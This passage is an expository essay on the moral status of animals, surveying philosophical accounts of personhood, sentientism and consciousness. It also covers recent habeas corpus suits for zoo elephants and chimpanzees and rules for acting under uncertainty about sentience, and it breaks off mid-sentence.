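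Sleepers raise a different difficulty, because someone in a dreamless sleep doesn't seem to want anything. Tooley amended his account so that people also have a right to what they would want if they were not unconscious, emotionally disturbed or conditioned to want something else. A slave whose owner had trained him to be content would still have a right to freedom. Critics may ask why the same allowance does not cover a baby, who would want to live if it were older. The difference is that a sleeper's brain still stores the concept of a continuing self, which the baby has yet to acquire, but someone who already thinks that babies have a right to life will wonder why this should matter so much.

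Some animals may have the concept. The scrub-jays that stored nuts in the room where they expected no breakfast were providing for a later need. In a 2006 experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, some bonobos and orangutans took a tool to their sleeping quarters and brought it back the next morning, when they could use it to get food. A chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo collected stones before the zoo opened and later threw them at visitors.

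The stone-thrower seems to have foreseen the visitors, but, like the jays, he may not have thought of himself as being there when they came. Scrub-jays may have a right to life if acting now for a later need is enough. But if an animal must have the thought "I will exist tomorrow", perhaps no animal qualifies, and many two-year-old children may not either. Tooley saw that, under the less demanding requirement, people who kill animals in the ordinary way may be murdering innocent persons, and he ended his article with that possibility.

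### What an animal loses when it dies

Death might also be bad for an animal that has no concept of death. A common view is that death harms whoever dies by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had. A three-year-old cow that could have lived to twenty loses seventeen years of grazing and company, whether or not it ever thought about them. But if only lost years counted, a newborn's death would be much worse for the newborn than a twenty-year-old woman's death would be for her, which many people doubt.

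In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan proposes that the harm of death depends on how much good the lost future would have contained and how strongly the individual who dies is connected, through memories, intentions and lasting desires, to the one who would have enjoyed that future. Suppose a woman loses 40 years worth 10 units each and a dog loses 8 years worth 5 units each, so her loss is 400 units and the dog's is 40. If her connection to her future is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the dog's is 0.2, the harms become 320 and 8, so her death is 40 times as bad instead of 10 times. Doubling the dog's connection would halve that ratio. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

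McMahan supports the second factor with an imaginary disease that will kill you in five years. The only cure would wipe out your memories and transform your personality, but you would then live a long and happy life. Many people would refuse the cure. They seem to care less about a future in which little of their present mind survives.

This discount does not apply to pain. A dog's pain on Friday is bad for the dog when it feels it, however weakly the dog on Monday was connected to its later self. McMahan therefore reaches something close to Singer's contrast between pain and death without requiring that an animal have a concept of itself. His account also fits the evidence better than Tooley's does, because memory and planning come in degrees, and an ape that saves a tool for the morning has more to lose by dying than an animal with almost no memory.

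The size of the victim's loss explains less well why killing people is wrong, since killing an old man is no less wrong than killing a young one. McMahan therefore holds that persons are owed a respect that does not vary with what they lose, and that the size of the loss determines how wrong a killing is only for beings below the threshold of personhood. Babies fall below it, and McMahan accepts with considerable unease that killing them would be less seriously wrong than killing an adult.

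### Regan's subjects of a life

Regan lowered the threshold in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), giving the strongest claims to every "subject-of-a-life". Such a being has beliefs and desires, perception and memory, a sense of the future, feelings of pleasure and pain, the ability to pursue its goals, and a life that can go well or badly for it. It doesn't need to reason about morality. Regan was confident that normal mammals a year or more old qualify.

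According to Regan, all subjects-of-a-life have the same inherent value, and nobody may harm one merely to benefit others. He thought utilitarians treat animals and people like cups, valuing the pleasure they hold but not the individuals themselves. On his view, raising another happy pig does not make up for killing one painlessly.

Animals below the threshold are a problem for Regan. A crab might feel pain but have no sense of the future. Regan said that being a subject-of-a-life is enough for inherent value but may not be necessary, so the crab might have inherent value too. But he did not explain what would give it that value, and without inherent value the crab has no right, on his theory, to a less painful death. He also could not say that the crab had a little inherent value, because he allowed no degrees of it.

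Regan did not think equal value made all deaths equally bad. If four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four, he would throw the dog overboard, because the dog would lose less by dying than any of the people would. He said he would throw a million dogs overboard to save the four people. That verdict follows if we compare losses one individual at a time and never add them up.

### The argument from species overlap

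All these accounts tie strong moral claims to mental capacities, and the capacities do not divide humans neatly from other animals. The argument from species overlap makes this into a challenge:

1. If a capacity is what gives a being strong moral claims, beings without it lack those claims.
2. Any capacity that all humans have is one that some animals have too.
3. Any capacity that no animal has is one that some humans lack.
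4. So if a capacity is what counts, either some animals have the claims that we grant to every human, or some humans do not have them.

The humans in question include newborn babies, people with profound intellectual disabilities and people with advanced dementia. The argument's older name, "the argument from marginal cases", has fallen out of favour partly because it suggests that these people are marginal. Strictly, "all humans" also includes babies born without most of their brain, who may feel nothing and share with everyone else only capacities that plants have too, such as growth. Most people who use the argument therefore have sentient humans in mind.

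The argument from marginal cases holds that animals and humans with similar mental capacities should have similar moral standing. Logic alone does not determine whether to raise the standing of the animals or lower that of the humans. Singer and Regan use the argument to raise the standing of animals. The philosopher R. G. Frey, who defended animal experiments, reluctantly concluded that he could not rule out similar experiments on some humans. Most people find that unacceptable, and some of them reject the idea that moral standing depends on individual capacities.

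Carl Cohen argued in a 1986 defence of animal experiments that rights belong to beings of a kind that can make moral claims on one another. Humans are of that kind, so even a human who cannot make such claims has rights, while a rat has none. James Rachels answered with an imaginary chimpanzee that learns to read, speak English and discuss science, and then asks to attend university. It would be absurd to refuse it a place just because normal chimpanzees cannot read. If we should judge this chimpanzee by what it can do, Cohen needs a reason to judge other individuals by what is normal for their species. A baby also belongs to many kinds, including mammals and sentient beings, and Cohen does not show why species is the one that confers rights.

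Shelly Kagan replies in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016) that it may matter what a being could have been. A woman whose brain was damaged at birth could have been a person, meaning a rational, self-conscious being, but a dog never could. Kagan suggests that this gives her a higher status than a dog with the same abilities, though perhaps not the full status of a person. This fits a common feeling that something has gone wrong in her life and not in the dog's. But being unlucky is different from having a stronger claim. A candidate who narrowly lost a presidential election could have been president but still cannot command the army. Kagan also has to say which possibilities count. If her disability were genetic instead, we would have to imagine her with different genes, and it would then be harder to say why we may not do the same for the dog.

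In *The Animals Issue* (1992), Carruthers defends a contract theory in which moral rules are those that rational agents would agree to live by. Animals cannot take part in the agreement, and rational agents have no need to protect animals for the animals' own sakes. Carruthers still includes babies and severely disabled adults, for two reasons. No sharp line separates them from other humans, so rules that excluded them would invite abuse. People also care so deeply for their children and relatives that a society that left them unprotected would not be stable.

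These are good reasons to have laws that protect babies, but they make a baby's claim depend on the feelings and mistakes of others. If an unwanted baby's death would upset nobody and set no precedent, it is hard to see what would be wrong with it on this account. The usual answer is that it would wrong the baby. Mark Rowlands has another objection. Contract theorists often ask what people would agree to if they did not know their own wealth or talents, since nobody deserves those. Nobody deserves to be rational either, so Rowlands thinks the contractors should also not know whether they will be rational. They would then want rules that protect animals. Carruthers can answer that the contract is meant to find rules for rational agents to live by together, but the two sides disagree about whether that is all morality is.

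### Elephants in court

Judges have had to consider some of the same arguments. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American nonprofit, has asked courts in several states for writs of habeas corpus on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants. Such a writ requires whoever is holding a person to justify the detention or release that person.

The Nonhuman Rights Project's best-known client is Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo and the one elephant that touched the mark on her head in the mirror test. The group wanted the zoo to send her to a sanctuary. Its experts described elephants as autonomous, self-aware animals with long memories and empathy, and the zoo did not seriously dispute this. The New York Court of Appeals ruled against Happy five to two in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), according to ABA Journal's *Happy the elephant isn’t a person entitled to freedom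 from detention*.

The majority held that Happy's abilities were irrelevant. They wrote that the writ "protects the right to liberty of humans because they are humans". They added that legal persons, including companies, can usually bear duties, and elephants cannot. They also objected that the writ is for immediate release, while the group wanted to move Happy from one confinement to another. They feared that giving elephants a right to liberty would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership, and asked what would then follow for dogs, pigs and chickens. They thought any change should be left to the legislature.

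Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, thought that the court should have asked whether keeping an elephant could ever be so cruel that the writ ought to be available, and that it was irrelevant whether Happy is a "person". He pointed out that judges had used the writ to free enslaved people whom the law regarded as property, and to help women and children with few legal rights of their own. He also rejected the argument about duties, saying that it confuses those who can confer rights with those who can hold them. Humans can confer rights on elephants even though elephants cannot confer rights on anyone. Judge Jenny Rivera also dissented and based the right to liberty on autonomy.

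The majority replied that Wilson seemed to need a test of intelligence to separate elephants from ants, and that he agreed nobody could apply such a test to humans. This reverses the argument from species overlap. The majority avoided the problem by resting the right on being human, much as Cohen does, but gave no moral reason why the right should depend on that. A court interpreting existing law may not need one. The comparison with slavery is also limited. Enslaved people were always persons in the moral sense, and the law was wrong to deny it, whereas the parties disagree about the moral standing of elephants.

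Colorado's judges relied more on the wording of a statute. *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) concerned five elderly African elephants. The trial judge had accepted, for the sake of argument, that they would be better off in a sanctuary. But Colorado law offers habeas corpus to "any person", and all six state Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that this means a human being, however sophisticated the animal. They said they would have reached the same result without the statute, because the right comes from being a person and not from passing a test of autonomy.

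The contract argument succeeded most clearly when the Michigan Court of Appeals (2025) ruled against seven chimpanzees at a private zoo. The judges drew on Thomas Hobbes and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone to argue that a person must be able to give up some liberty in exchange for the protection of the law. CBS News' *Chimpanzees don't have human rights, must stay in Michigan zoo, court rules* quotes the judges as writing that an exception for intelligent animals would have "no natural stopping point".

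In July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, objecting that the contract argument would also deny the writ to humans who are too young or too ill to make agreements. She cited philosophers, including Singer, who told the court that Locke believed people have natural rights before there is any government. Her objection defeats the claim that legal personhood requires the ability to make agreements, but it doesn't establish that chimpanzees are legal persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project has since asked the court to reconsider in its *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026).

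In October 2026 the group lost again over five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh Zoo. In the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (2026), the judge wrote, "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." Chattels are movable property. The court adopted the opinion of the trial judge, who had called elephants "remarkable nonhumans" but found from the statutes and dictionaries that a natural person is a human being.

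None of these courts decided whether an elephant is a person in Locke's sense. The group's lawyers argued that elephants have a legal right because they are autonomous and self-aware, qualities close to what Locke and Kant meant by personhood. The judges mostly took "person" to mean a human being or a bearer of legal duties, so they could accept nearly all the evidence about elephant minds and still rule for the zoos. Courts in another legal system might rule differently, as an Argentine judge did in 2016 by granting habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia, who then moved from a zoo in Mendoza to a sanctuary in Brazil.

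The next American decision will come from Hawaii. In January 2026 the state's intermediate appeals court ruled against Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, in a case that had narrowed to whether "person" always means "human", according to Aloha State Daily's *Are elephants people?* (2026). The Hawaii Supreme Court heard their appeal on 9 November. Their lawyer asked the justices only to allow a hearing on whether the elephants can go free, not to release them, Angarone (2026) reports in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*.

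## Which mental capacity grounds moral concern

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that what matters in how people treat animals is not whether they can reason or speak but "Can they suffer?" Peter Singer made this the test of moral status in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he called the capacity for suffering and enjoyment "a prerequisite for having interests at all". On his view, a stone has no interests, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because kicking makes it suffer.

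The argument has four premises:

1. A being has moral status only if it has interests.
2. A being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things.
3. Any being that can suffer or enjoy things has an interest in suffering less and enjoying more.
4. Every being's interests deserve consideration, whatever its species.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a being without feelings has no moral status, and premises 3 and 4 imply that every being with feelings does. Together they imply affective sentientism, the view that a being has moral status if and only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, a chicken almost certainly has moral status. A bee does too if anything feels good or bad to it, which the experiments have not settled.

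Philosophers who reject the conclusion mostly dispute premise 2. Some think that any conscious being has moral status, even if none of its experiences feel good or bad, a view called consciousness sentientism. Others think that a being can have interests without being conscious.

### Five zombies and a chicken

Chalmers is sympathetic to consciousness sentientism and thinks affective sentientism is almost obviously false. He tests both views with imaginary beings. A philosophical zombie behaves like a human, and may even have the same kind of brain, but has no experiences. If a runaway trolley is heading for a conscious human and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill five zombies, many people think you should. Chalmers is even surer that you should save the human if diverting the trolley would kill only one zombie. If these judgements are right, consciousness matters a great deal.

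To test whether zombies, which behave like us but lack consciousness, count for nothing morally, Chalmers imagines a choice between saving one conscious chicken and saving a planet of zombies, leaving aside any good the zombies might do for others. If only conscious beings have moral status, you should save the chicken. People disagree sharply about this case, and Chalmers finds his own intuitions unclear. In practice he would save the zombies, partly because he might be wrong about whether they matter. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, eight billion zombies have the same expected moral value as eight million chickens. He also allows that intelligence or agency might give zombies some moral status, much as some environmental philosophers think that trees have some.

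### Philosophical Vulcans

Zombies lack all conscious experience, including feelings, so we cannot use them to tell whether feelings or consciousness in general matters morally. To separate the two, Chalmers imagines philosophical Vulcans, named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. A philosophical Vulcan consciously sees, hears and thinks, but unlike Mr Spock, who has some feelings, it never finds anything pleasant or unpleasant. It may still have goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around it.

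Chalmers thinks that Vulcans have moral status, which affective sentientism denies. He thinks that killing one to save an hour's drive would be monstrous, and that killing five to save one human would be wrong. He wouldn't choose to become a Vulcan, because he would lose much of what makes his life good, but he thinks a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's.

Chalmers supports this with an argument about people whose feelings vary little. Suppose most people's experiences range from −100 to +100 in how bad or good they feel, while one woman's range only from −1 to +1. If she matters as much as anyone else, it is odd that a Vulcan, whose range is only slightly narrower, should not matter at all. If she matters a hundredth as much, then real people with muted feelings also matter less, which he finds monstrous too.

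This argument works well against anyone who measures moral status by how much a being can feel. An affective sentientist could instead treat feeling as a threshold. The woman would then have full status and a Vulcan none, despite the small difference in how much they feel, because things can go well or badly for her but not for it. However, this reply assumes that nothing can go well or badly for a Vulcan, which is the point in dispute.

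### Can a Vulcan want anything?

Some philosophers, including Galen Strawson, think that to want something is partly to be disposed to feel pleased at getting it. Kant seems to have had a similar thought, since he wrote that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know about objects "without being moved by them". If this is right, Vulcans want nothing and therefore have no interests, so they are not a counterexample to premise 2.

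Chalmers replies that people are often motivated to do dull things that give them no pleasure. He also cites evidence that the brain has separate systems for wanting and liking. Some desires come from feeling, such as the desire for a meal you will enjoy. Others come from judging that something is important, as his own desire to advance science may. A Vulcan would lack only the desires based on feeling.

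Luke Roelofs has suggested a compromise, on which a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it, which would give Vulcans moral status. Chalmers finds this view much more tenable than affective sentientism but worries that it might exclude a "pure thinker", a being that has rich conscious thoughts about mathematics but no senses, feelings or urge to act. He thinks killing one would be a very serious wrong.

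The choice between the two kinds of sentientism may make little practical difference for animals. Chalmers thinks good and bad feelings were among the first kinds of consciousness to evolve, so if bees are conscious at all, they very plausibly feel pain. He expects the choice to matter more for artificial systems, which might consciously perceive and think before they could feel anything good or bad.

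An animal's mental capacities could affect how much moral status it has. Chalmers is attracted to the idea that any experience gives a being partial moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status. On this view, a bee with only simple experiences would have partial status, while a chicken that consciously thought about anything would have the same status as a human. Few people would accept this about the chicken, and Chalmers concedes that he might have to add further conditions.

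### The case against Vulcans

Smithies defends affective sentientism in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. He shares some of the intuitions about trolleys but doesn't trust them. He argues that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to save time on the way to work, yet nobody can wrong a painting, which matters because of what it means to beings who can enjoy it. Our reluctance to kill Vulcans may likewise reflect their importance to others. Chalmers answers that even if we stipulate that the Vulcan's death would affect nobody else, killing it would still seem about as bad as killing a human.

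That is a fair answer, but it depends on our imagining Vulcans correctly. Anyone who pictures a reserved scientist with quiet pleasures is picturing an ordinary human. Smithies describes an injured motorcyclist who is pleased that he survived, even though an anaesthetic has numbed all his senses. A Vulcan could not be pleased about surviving or about anything else. It would feel no relief when its sick child recovered and no satisfaction when an experiment worked.

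Smithies also describes a Vulcan that is clearly not a person. The Blob drifts along the ocean floor, unable to move itself. It has sensations and simple thoughts such as "That is red", but it doesn't care whether red things come or go, or whether it goes on existing. It is a Vulcan because it is conscious but feels nothing good or bad. It is hard to see how anyone could make its life better or worse.

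Chalmers is unsure whether a simpler blob that experiences only brightness deserves moral concern. If he had to exclude it, he would require a being to have conscious feelings, thoughts or actions, and a blob that can think would still qualify. People's intuitions about such cases are unclear, and Smithies doesn't want to base his argument on them.

His main argument is about explanation. Both philosophers are inclined to think that zombies have no moral status, and Smithies asks why they have none. He reasons as follows:

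1. Things can be good or bad for a being only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act.
2. These attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleased or displeased about things.
3. So nothing can be good or bad for a being that cannot feel pleased or displeased.

This criterion excludes zombies, but it also excludes Vulcans. If Vulcans matter because they have goals, then zombies matter too, since they pursue goals in the same way. If Vulcans matter simply because they are conscious, then the Blob matters too.

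Smithies supports premise 1 with the philosopher Peter Railton's view that nothing could be good for a person if it could never engage that person at all. For premise 2 he uses Warren Quinn's example of a man with an urge to turn on any radio that is off. The man doesn't want music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning on radios. His urge explains what he does but seems to give him no reason to do it. Smithies thinks this is because the man feels no pleasure at the thought of the radio being on.

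The man in Quinn's example has an urge to turn on radios but gets no pleasure from it. He also doesn't think it is worth doing, and Quinn himself thought this was what was missing. Vulcans do think science is worth doing. Smithies replies that such a belief gives someone a reason only if it is justified, and that the reason comes from whatever justifies the belief. Chalmers points out that the same could be said of mathematical beliefs. Philosophers have several ways of stopping this regress of justification, such as allowing that some beliefs need no further support. The radio example is therefore good evidence that a bare urge gives nobody a reason, but it doesn't show that only pleasure can give someone a reason.

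### If Vulcans matter, do zombies?

The other half of the argument is harder to answer. If Vulcans matter because they pursue what they judge valuable, zombies seem to do that too. A zombie could believe that sunsets are beautiful, stay loyal to its friends and give up its life for a cause it considered noble.

In his 2018 book, Joshua Shepherd held that the value of experience lies partly in its good and bad feelings. According to Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Shepherd now finds it plausible that a being can have moral status because it has "cognitive contact" with things of value, which need not involve consciousness. Knowing that a painting is beautiful might be such contact, whether or not the knower consciously experiences the painting. So the reasons for extending the grounds of moral status from feelings to consciousness may also support extending them beyond consciousness.

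Those who extend moral concern to Vulcans but not to zombies have to explain why experience matters morally. Chalmers suggests that things are meaningful only to a conscious being, so only such a being has anything to gain or lose. This may be true, but it nearly restates what he is trying to explain. He remains undecided about the moral status of zombies.

This alternative to sentientism would do little to justify moral concern for a bee, which may know where the best nectar is without knowing that anything is valuable. The same is probably true of a chicken. Justifying concern for either animal would require a view that treats simpler goals as morally relevant.

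### Doubts about what pain tells us

Chalmers and Smithies agree that it matters whether a being feels pain. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, asks how anyone knows this. He assumes materialism, the view that minds are nothing more than physical processes. Yet pain seems simple, directly known and unlike anything in a brain to the person who has it. Materialists must therefore say either that consciousness does not exist, as illusionists do, or that it exists but is very different from how it seems. If it does not exist, it cannot give any being moral status. Kammerer gives two arguments that it is probably not morally special if it exists but is not what it seems.

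One starts from the claim that there is often no fact about whether an animal is conscious:

1. For many animals, there is no fact about whether they are conscious.
2. If consciousness grounds moral status, there is then no fact about whether those animals have moral status.
3. There is nearly always a fact about whether an animal has moral status.
4. So consciousness does not ground moral status.

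Premise 3 is there because people have to decide how to treat these animals, and their decision would be arbitrary if it depended on how they chose to define "conscious".

Kammerer's other argument would work even if there were no borderline cases of consciousness in animals. Many moral beliefs that once seemed obvious were wrong, such as the ancient Greek belief that slavery was acceptable. The belief that pain is bad seems much safer, because we need only attend to a pain to know that it is bad. But if materialism is true, attending to a pain misleads us about what pain is. Kammerer thinks we should then be wary of relying on it to judge the value of pain. He compares us to people who revere the will of God, then come to think that "God" is only a name for nature and so lose their old reason for obeying God's will.

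This shows at most that our main reason for considering felt pain worse than similar unconscious processes is weaker than it seems. Felt pain could still be worse. Someone who rejects materialism can also reject both arguments.

### Dung's reply

In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung thinks a materialist can answer both arguments. Dung thinks our concept of consciousness may include many beliefs about what consciousness does, for example that people are usually conscious of what they report seeing. These beliefs could narrow down which physical process the concept refers to. The claim that there is often no fact about consciousness assumes that the concept includes few such beliefs.

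A few borderline animals might remain, but morality has other borderline cases. If you ought to give $10 a month to charity but have no duty to give a million, it is implausible that the duty stops at an exact cent. The other proposed grounds for moral status, such as preferences or reason, also have borderline cases.

Dung thinks that attending to our own experiences is a reliable way to learn some things about them but not others. We can tell quite well whether we are in pain or seeing a red tomato, but we are misled when experience seems non-physical. Dung thinks we can trust the judgement that *this* is bad, made while attending to a pain, because it is compatible with the pain being physical or non-physical. He adds that we have other reasons to think consciousness matters. For instance, surgeons give anaesthetics largely because an operation is much worse for a patient who feels it.

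### Kammerer's rejoinder

*Sentientism still under threat* (Kammerer, 2024) argues in part that Dung defends too weak a claim. Dung claims only that consciousness sometimes contributes to a being's moral status, while Kammerer's target was the stronger claim that conscious states matter much more than the unconscious states most like them. The weaker claim doesn't imply the stronger one, just as the fact that men have rights doesn't imply that being a man gives anyone rights that women lack.

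Kammerer also doubts that our beliefs about consciousness can settle what the word refers to. Suppose he regularly meets someone he knows as Bob, who is really a pair of twins, Elias and Ernest, taking turns. His belief that Bob is one person doesn't make "Bob" refer to Ernest rather than Elias. Our beliefs about consciousness also support conflicting answers. Many people think that a nation passing messages to imitate a brain would not be conscious, which suggests that consciousness requires neurons. Many also think that they would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced their neurons with silicon parts that did the same job, which suggests that consciousness doesn't require neurons.

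Most people are nearly certain that felt pain is bad in a special way. Kammerer thinks they should lose much of that confidence when they learn that their view of their own experience is mistaken in other ways. He compares them to a reader who believes the Bible is infallible, who should be troubled by a single mistake in it, while a reader who believes only that it contains some history should not be much troubled.

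Kammerer is right that we can't claim to be certain that pain is bad. But we may still have better grounds for believing it than for most of our moral beliefs. The example of anaesthetics gives this belief some support, though not wholly independent support, since people know how bad an operation would be without them partly because they have felt pain. Kammerer says it is hard to tell how much his argument should lower our confidence.

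If he is right, a chicken's pain might still be bad, but we would need a reason other than how it feels to think so. If Dung is right, felt pain still matters, so a chicken that can feel pain would still have moral status, and there would probably be a fact about whether a bee can feel pain.

### Birch on animals without a mammal's brain

Unlike Dung, Birch considers what follows if there is no fact about whether many animals are conscious. He starts from a principle meant to suit people with different moral theories, which is that interests that register in a being's conscious experience deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. In most animals, interests would register as good or bad feelings. A Vulcan could be consciously aware that its projects were succeeding or failing. An animal that experienced only slight brightness would not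 get this priority, because none of its interests would register in that experience.

Papineau argued that, on a popular form of materialism, the concept of consciousness may not determine whether it refers to a function of the brain or to the mechanism that performs that function in the mammalian cortex. In that case, if birds, fish and insects have the function but not the mechanism, there is no fact about whether their interests deserve the higher priority that consciousness would give them.

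Birch considers four rules for acting in that situation:

- Each person may choose whether to treat these animals as conscious, but must then stick to the choice.
- Everyone must treat them exactly like definitely conscious animals wherever they might suffer.
- Everyone must treat them as conscious, but the interests of definitely conscious animals always come first.
- Everyone must treat them as conscious, but the interests of definitely conscious animals count for more.

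Birch finds all four troubling. Under the first, an arbitrary choice would decide how a person treats most of the animal kingdom. Under the second, someone who could save only one animal from torture would have no reason to prefer one that was definitely conscious. The other two favour mammals merely because their brains work like ours. He imagines a species of bird that evolves the ability to do moral philosophy. By the same reasoning, its philosophers could put the interests of mammals, including humans, behind those of birds.

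A chicken and a bee might both have the function but lack the mechanism. There would then be no answer to whether either is conscious, even though the chicken seems more like us, while a mouse would definitely be conscious. Birch thinks this is a reason to hope that some other theory is true, but he doesn't count it as evidence against this one, since that would be wishful thinking.

### Frustrated desires

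Other philosophers avoid the problem by denying that a being must be conscious to have interests. In 1999 Carruthers described a man called Phenumb, whom Chalmers counts as a forerunner of his Vulcans. Phenumb feels pain, but his desires involve no feelings, so he is neither glad when he gets what he wants nor disappointed when he doesn't. If we can still sympathise with Phenumb when his plans fail, then not getting what he wants is itself bad for him. The same could be true of an animal that has desires but isn't conscious. People might still owe such an animal nothing, as the contract theory Carruthers defended in 1992 implies.

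Kammerer thinks something similar could replace sentientism. On this view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop. Researchers can study what animals want by seeing what they will work for or give up. Hens that squeeze through gaps to reach a nest and bees that put up with hot feeders for better syrup would both count morally, even if nobody found out whether they are conscious. Kammerer wouldn't draw a sharp line around the animals that matter. He thinks desires range from very simple ones, which some biologists attribute even to bacteria, to complex ones, such as a person's wish to go on caring about something. He also thinks more complex desires matter more, so a hen's desires might count for more than a bee's.

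The case of the man with an urge to turn on radios is a serious problem for this view, because acting on his motivation seems to do him no good. If wanting is only a matter of being motivated, it is unclear why a bee's wants should matter. If wanting also requires feeling, we must again ask whether the bee is conscious. Kammerer leaves open how we could justify beliefs about what is good or bad once we stop relying on how experiences feel.

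### Levy on insects and people

The philosophers Irina Mikhalevich and Russell Powell argue that people should take the welfare of invertebrates seriously. They assume that only conscious beings have moral standing. Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, thinks they should drop this assumption. It is still reasonable to doubt that insects are conscious, but less reasonable to doubt that they have some kind of mental states, which could give them moral standing even if they feel nothing. Howard and Symonds (2020), in a commentary that discusses how much bees can learn, are inclined to agree that sentience is not the only thing that counts.

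In a later paper, Levy discusses the view, held by some philosophers, that consciousness gives each of us a special moral protection against being sacrificed for the benefit of others. But many other vertebrates are almost certainly conscious, so a chicken would have the same protection as a person, which hardly anyone believes. Levy thinks factory farming is wrong, but he still thinks we should save a human rather than an animal when the numbers are equal. He suspects that the difference lies in what minds can do. He also reports that, apart from pain, his own experiences seem weaker than those other people describe, and he asks whether that would make it less wrong to kill him.

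Levy's argument about chickens shows that consciousness cannot be the only thing that determines how much protection a being has, but it does not show that a being can have moral status without consciousness. A chicken could have moral status because it feels, and a human could have more because of further abilities. Levy allows that consciousness may be enough to give a being some moral value. If he is right that consciousness isn't necessary, a bee would have some moral claim on us because of its mental abilities, and a chicken would probably have a stronger one.

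### Agency without feeling

Delon rejects premise 2 in *Agential value*. He accepts that all sentient beings have moral status but holds that all agents do too. On his view, things can go well for an agent because it achieves its aims, or because it is doing what agents do, such as exploring, playing and making decisions. *Consider the agent in the arthropod* (Delon, Cook and colleagues, 2020) concludes that arthropods, such as insects and crabs, can have moral standing whether or not they are sentient.

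On this view, a cage could harm a hen by stopping her from exploring or making a nest, as well as by making her feel frustrated. It could be bad for a bee to lose the chance to forage or roll balls, even if the bee felt nothing.

But a paramecium also swims away from strong salt solution, and Delon doesn't think that being alive is enough for moral status. He therefore needs an account of agency that includes the bee and excludes the paramecium. One possibility is to require flexible choice, which the bees showed at the hot feeders.

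Flexible choice of this kind is also some of the better evidence that bees have feelings. This makes Delon's view hard to test on real animals, because any animal that is clearly an agent might well feel something too. The bee's choices could be enough to give it moral status on Delon's view, while on Singer's they only make it more probable that the bee has it.

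## Acting when sentience is uncertain

Shrimp farmers, cooks and lawmakers have to decide how shrimp die before scientists know whether shrimp feel pain. They can err by protecting an animal that feels nothing or by neglecting one that suffers.

### The costs of the two errors

Suppose a town requires restaurants to stun lobsters before boiling them. If lobsters feel nothing, the restaurants have bought equipment they didn't need. Without the rule, if lobsters do feel pain, each one may spend about two minutes in agony. The town can repeal an unnecessary rule, but it can't undo the suffering of lobsters that have already died. For reasons like these, Birch thinks neglecting a sentient being tends to do more harm than protecting one that isn't sentient.

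Doctors have neglected human patients in this way. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Birch describes an expert task force that confidently declared in 1994, when the science of consciousness barely existed, that patients in a vegetative state could feel no pain. Surgeons performed major operations on infants without anaesthesia until the 1980s.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, doubt that neglect is generally the worse error. To know whether it is, we would need to know how often people make each error and how much harm each does, which depends on the science in dispute. They imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. If you save the ants and they turn out to feel nothing, your neighbour has died for no reason. Birch's claim is convincing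 for lobsters, because stunning is cheap and the suffering might be severe, but it is much less convincing when a precaution would lead to a person's death.

### Three rules

The strictest rule is to withhold protection from an animal until someone proves that it is sentient. Scientists often treat factual claims this way to avoid believing false ones. But nobody has proved that chickens are sentient well enough to satisfy a determined sceptic, so the rule would allow cooks to boil chickens alive.

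Relaxing the rule to protect any animal that is probably sentient would give full protection to an animal with a 51% chance of being sentient and none to one with a 49% chance. We do not treat other risks this way. A driver who thinks there is a 30% chance that a child is behind the car should look before reversing.

*The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo, 2018) compares three rules for treating a being when we are unsure whether it is sentient. A permissive rule lets us treat it as non-sentient. A precautionary principle requires us to treat it as sentient. An expected value principle requires us to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. For example, if a shrimp has a 20% chance of being sentient, and its pain would count for 10 units if it were, then its pain counts for 2 units under the expected value principle. We should prevent the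 pain if doing so harms people by 1 unit, but not if it harms them by 3. Sebo finds the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the permissive rule.

In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, Sebo (2024) proposes a minimum standard that he thinks people with different moral views can accept. If a being has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering morally, we should give it at least some consideration when our decisions affect it. He leaves open whether beings with smaller chances deserve any consideration, and whether beings with larger chances deserve more. He frames the standard in terms of "mattering" because we may be wrong about ethics as well as about animals. A bee, for example, might matter because it feels, or because it pursues goals, whether or not it feels anything.

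Birch's rule is to take precautions in proportion to the risk. He bases it on the duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, which he thinks every reasonable moral view accepts. Kantians, utilitarians, Christians and Jains disagree about why the duty exists and how much it requires, but all would condemn torturing a dog for fun. Suffering is gratuitous in Birch's sense if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the people responsible don't take proportionate steps to prevent it.

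Birch thinks this duty requires people to consider precautions when it is uncertain whether an animal can suffer. A cook who has never looked into whether crabs feel pain is negligent, and one who knows that they might but does nothing about it is reckless. Both are at fault even if they believe that crabs feel nothing.

### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

Birch doesn't require people to consider precautions for everything that might conceivably feel. He reserves this for sentience candidates. A sentience candidate is a system for which the evidence meets two conditions:

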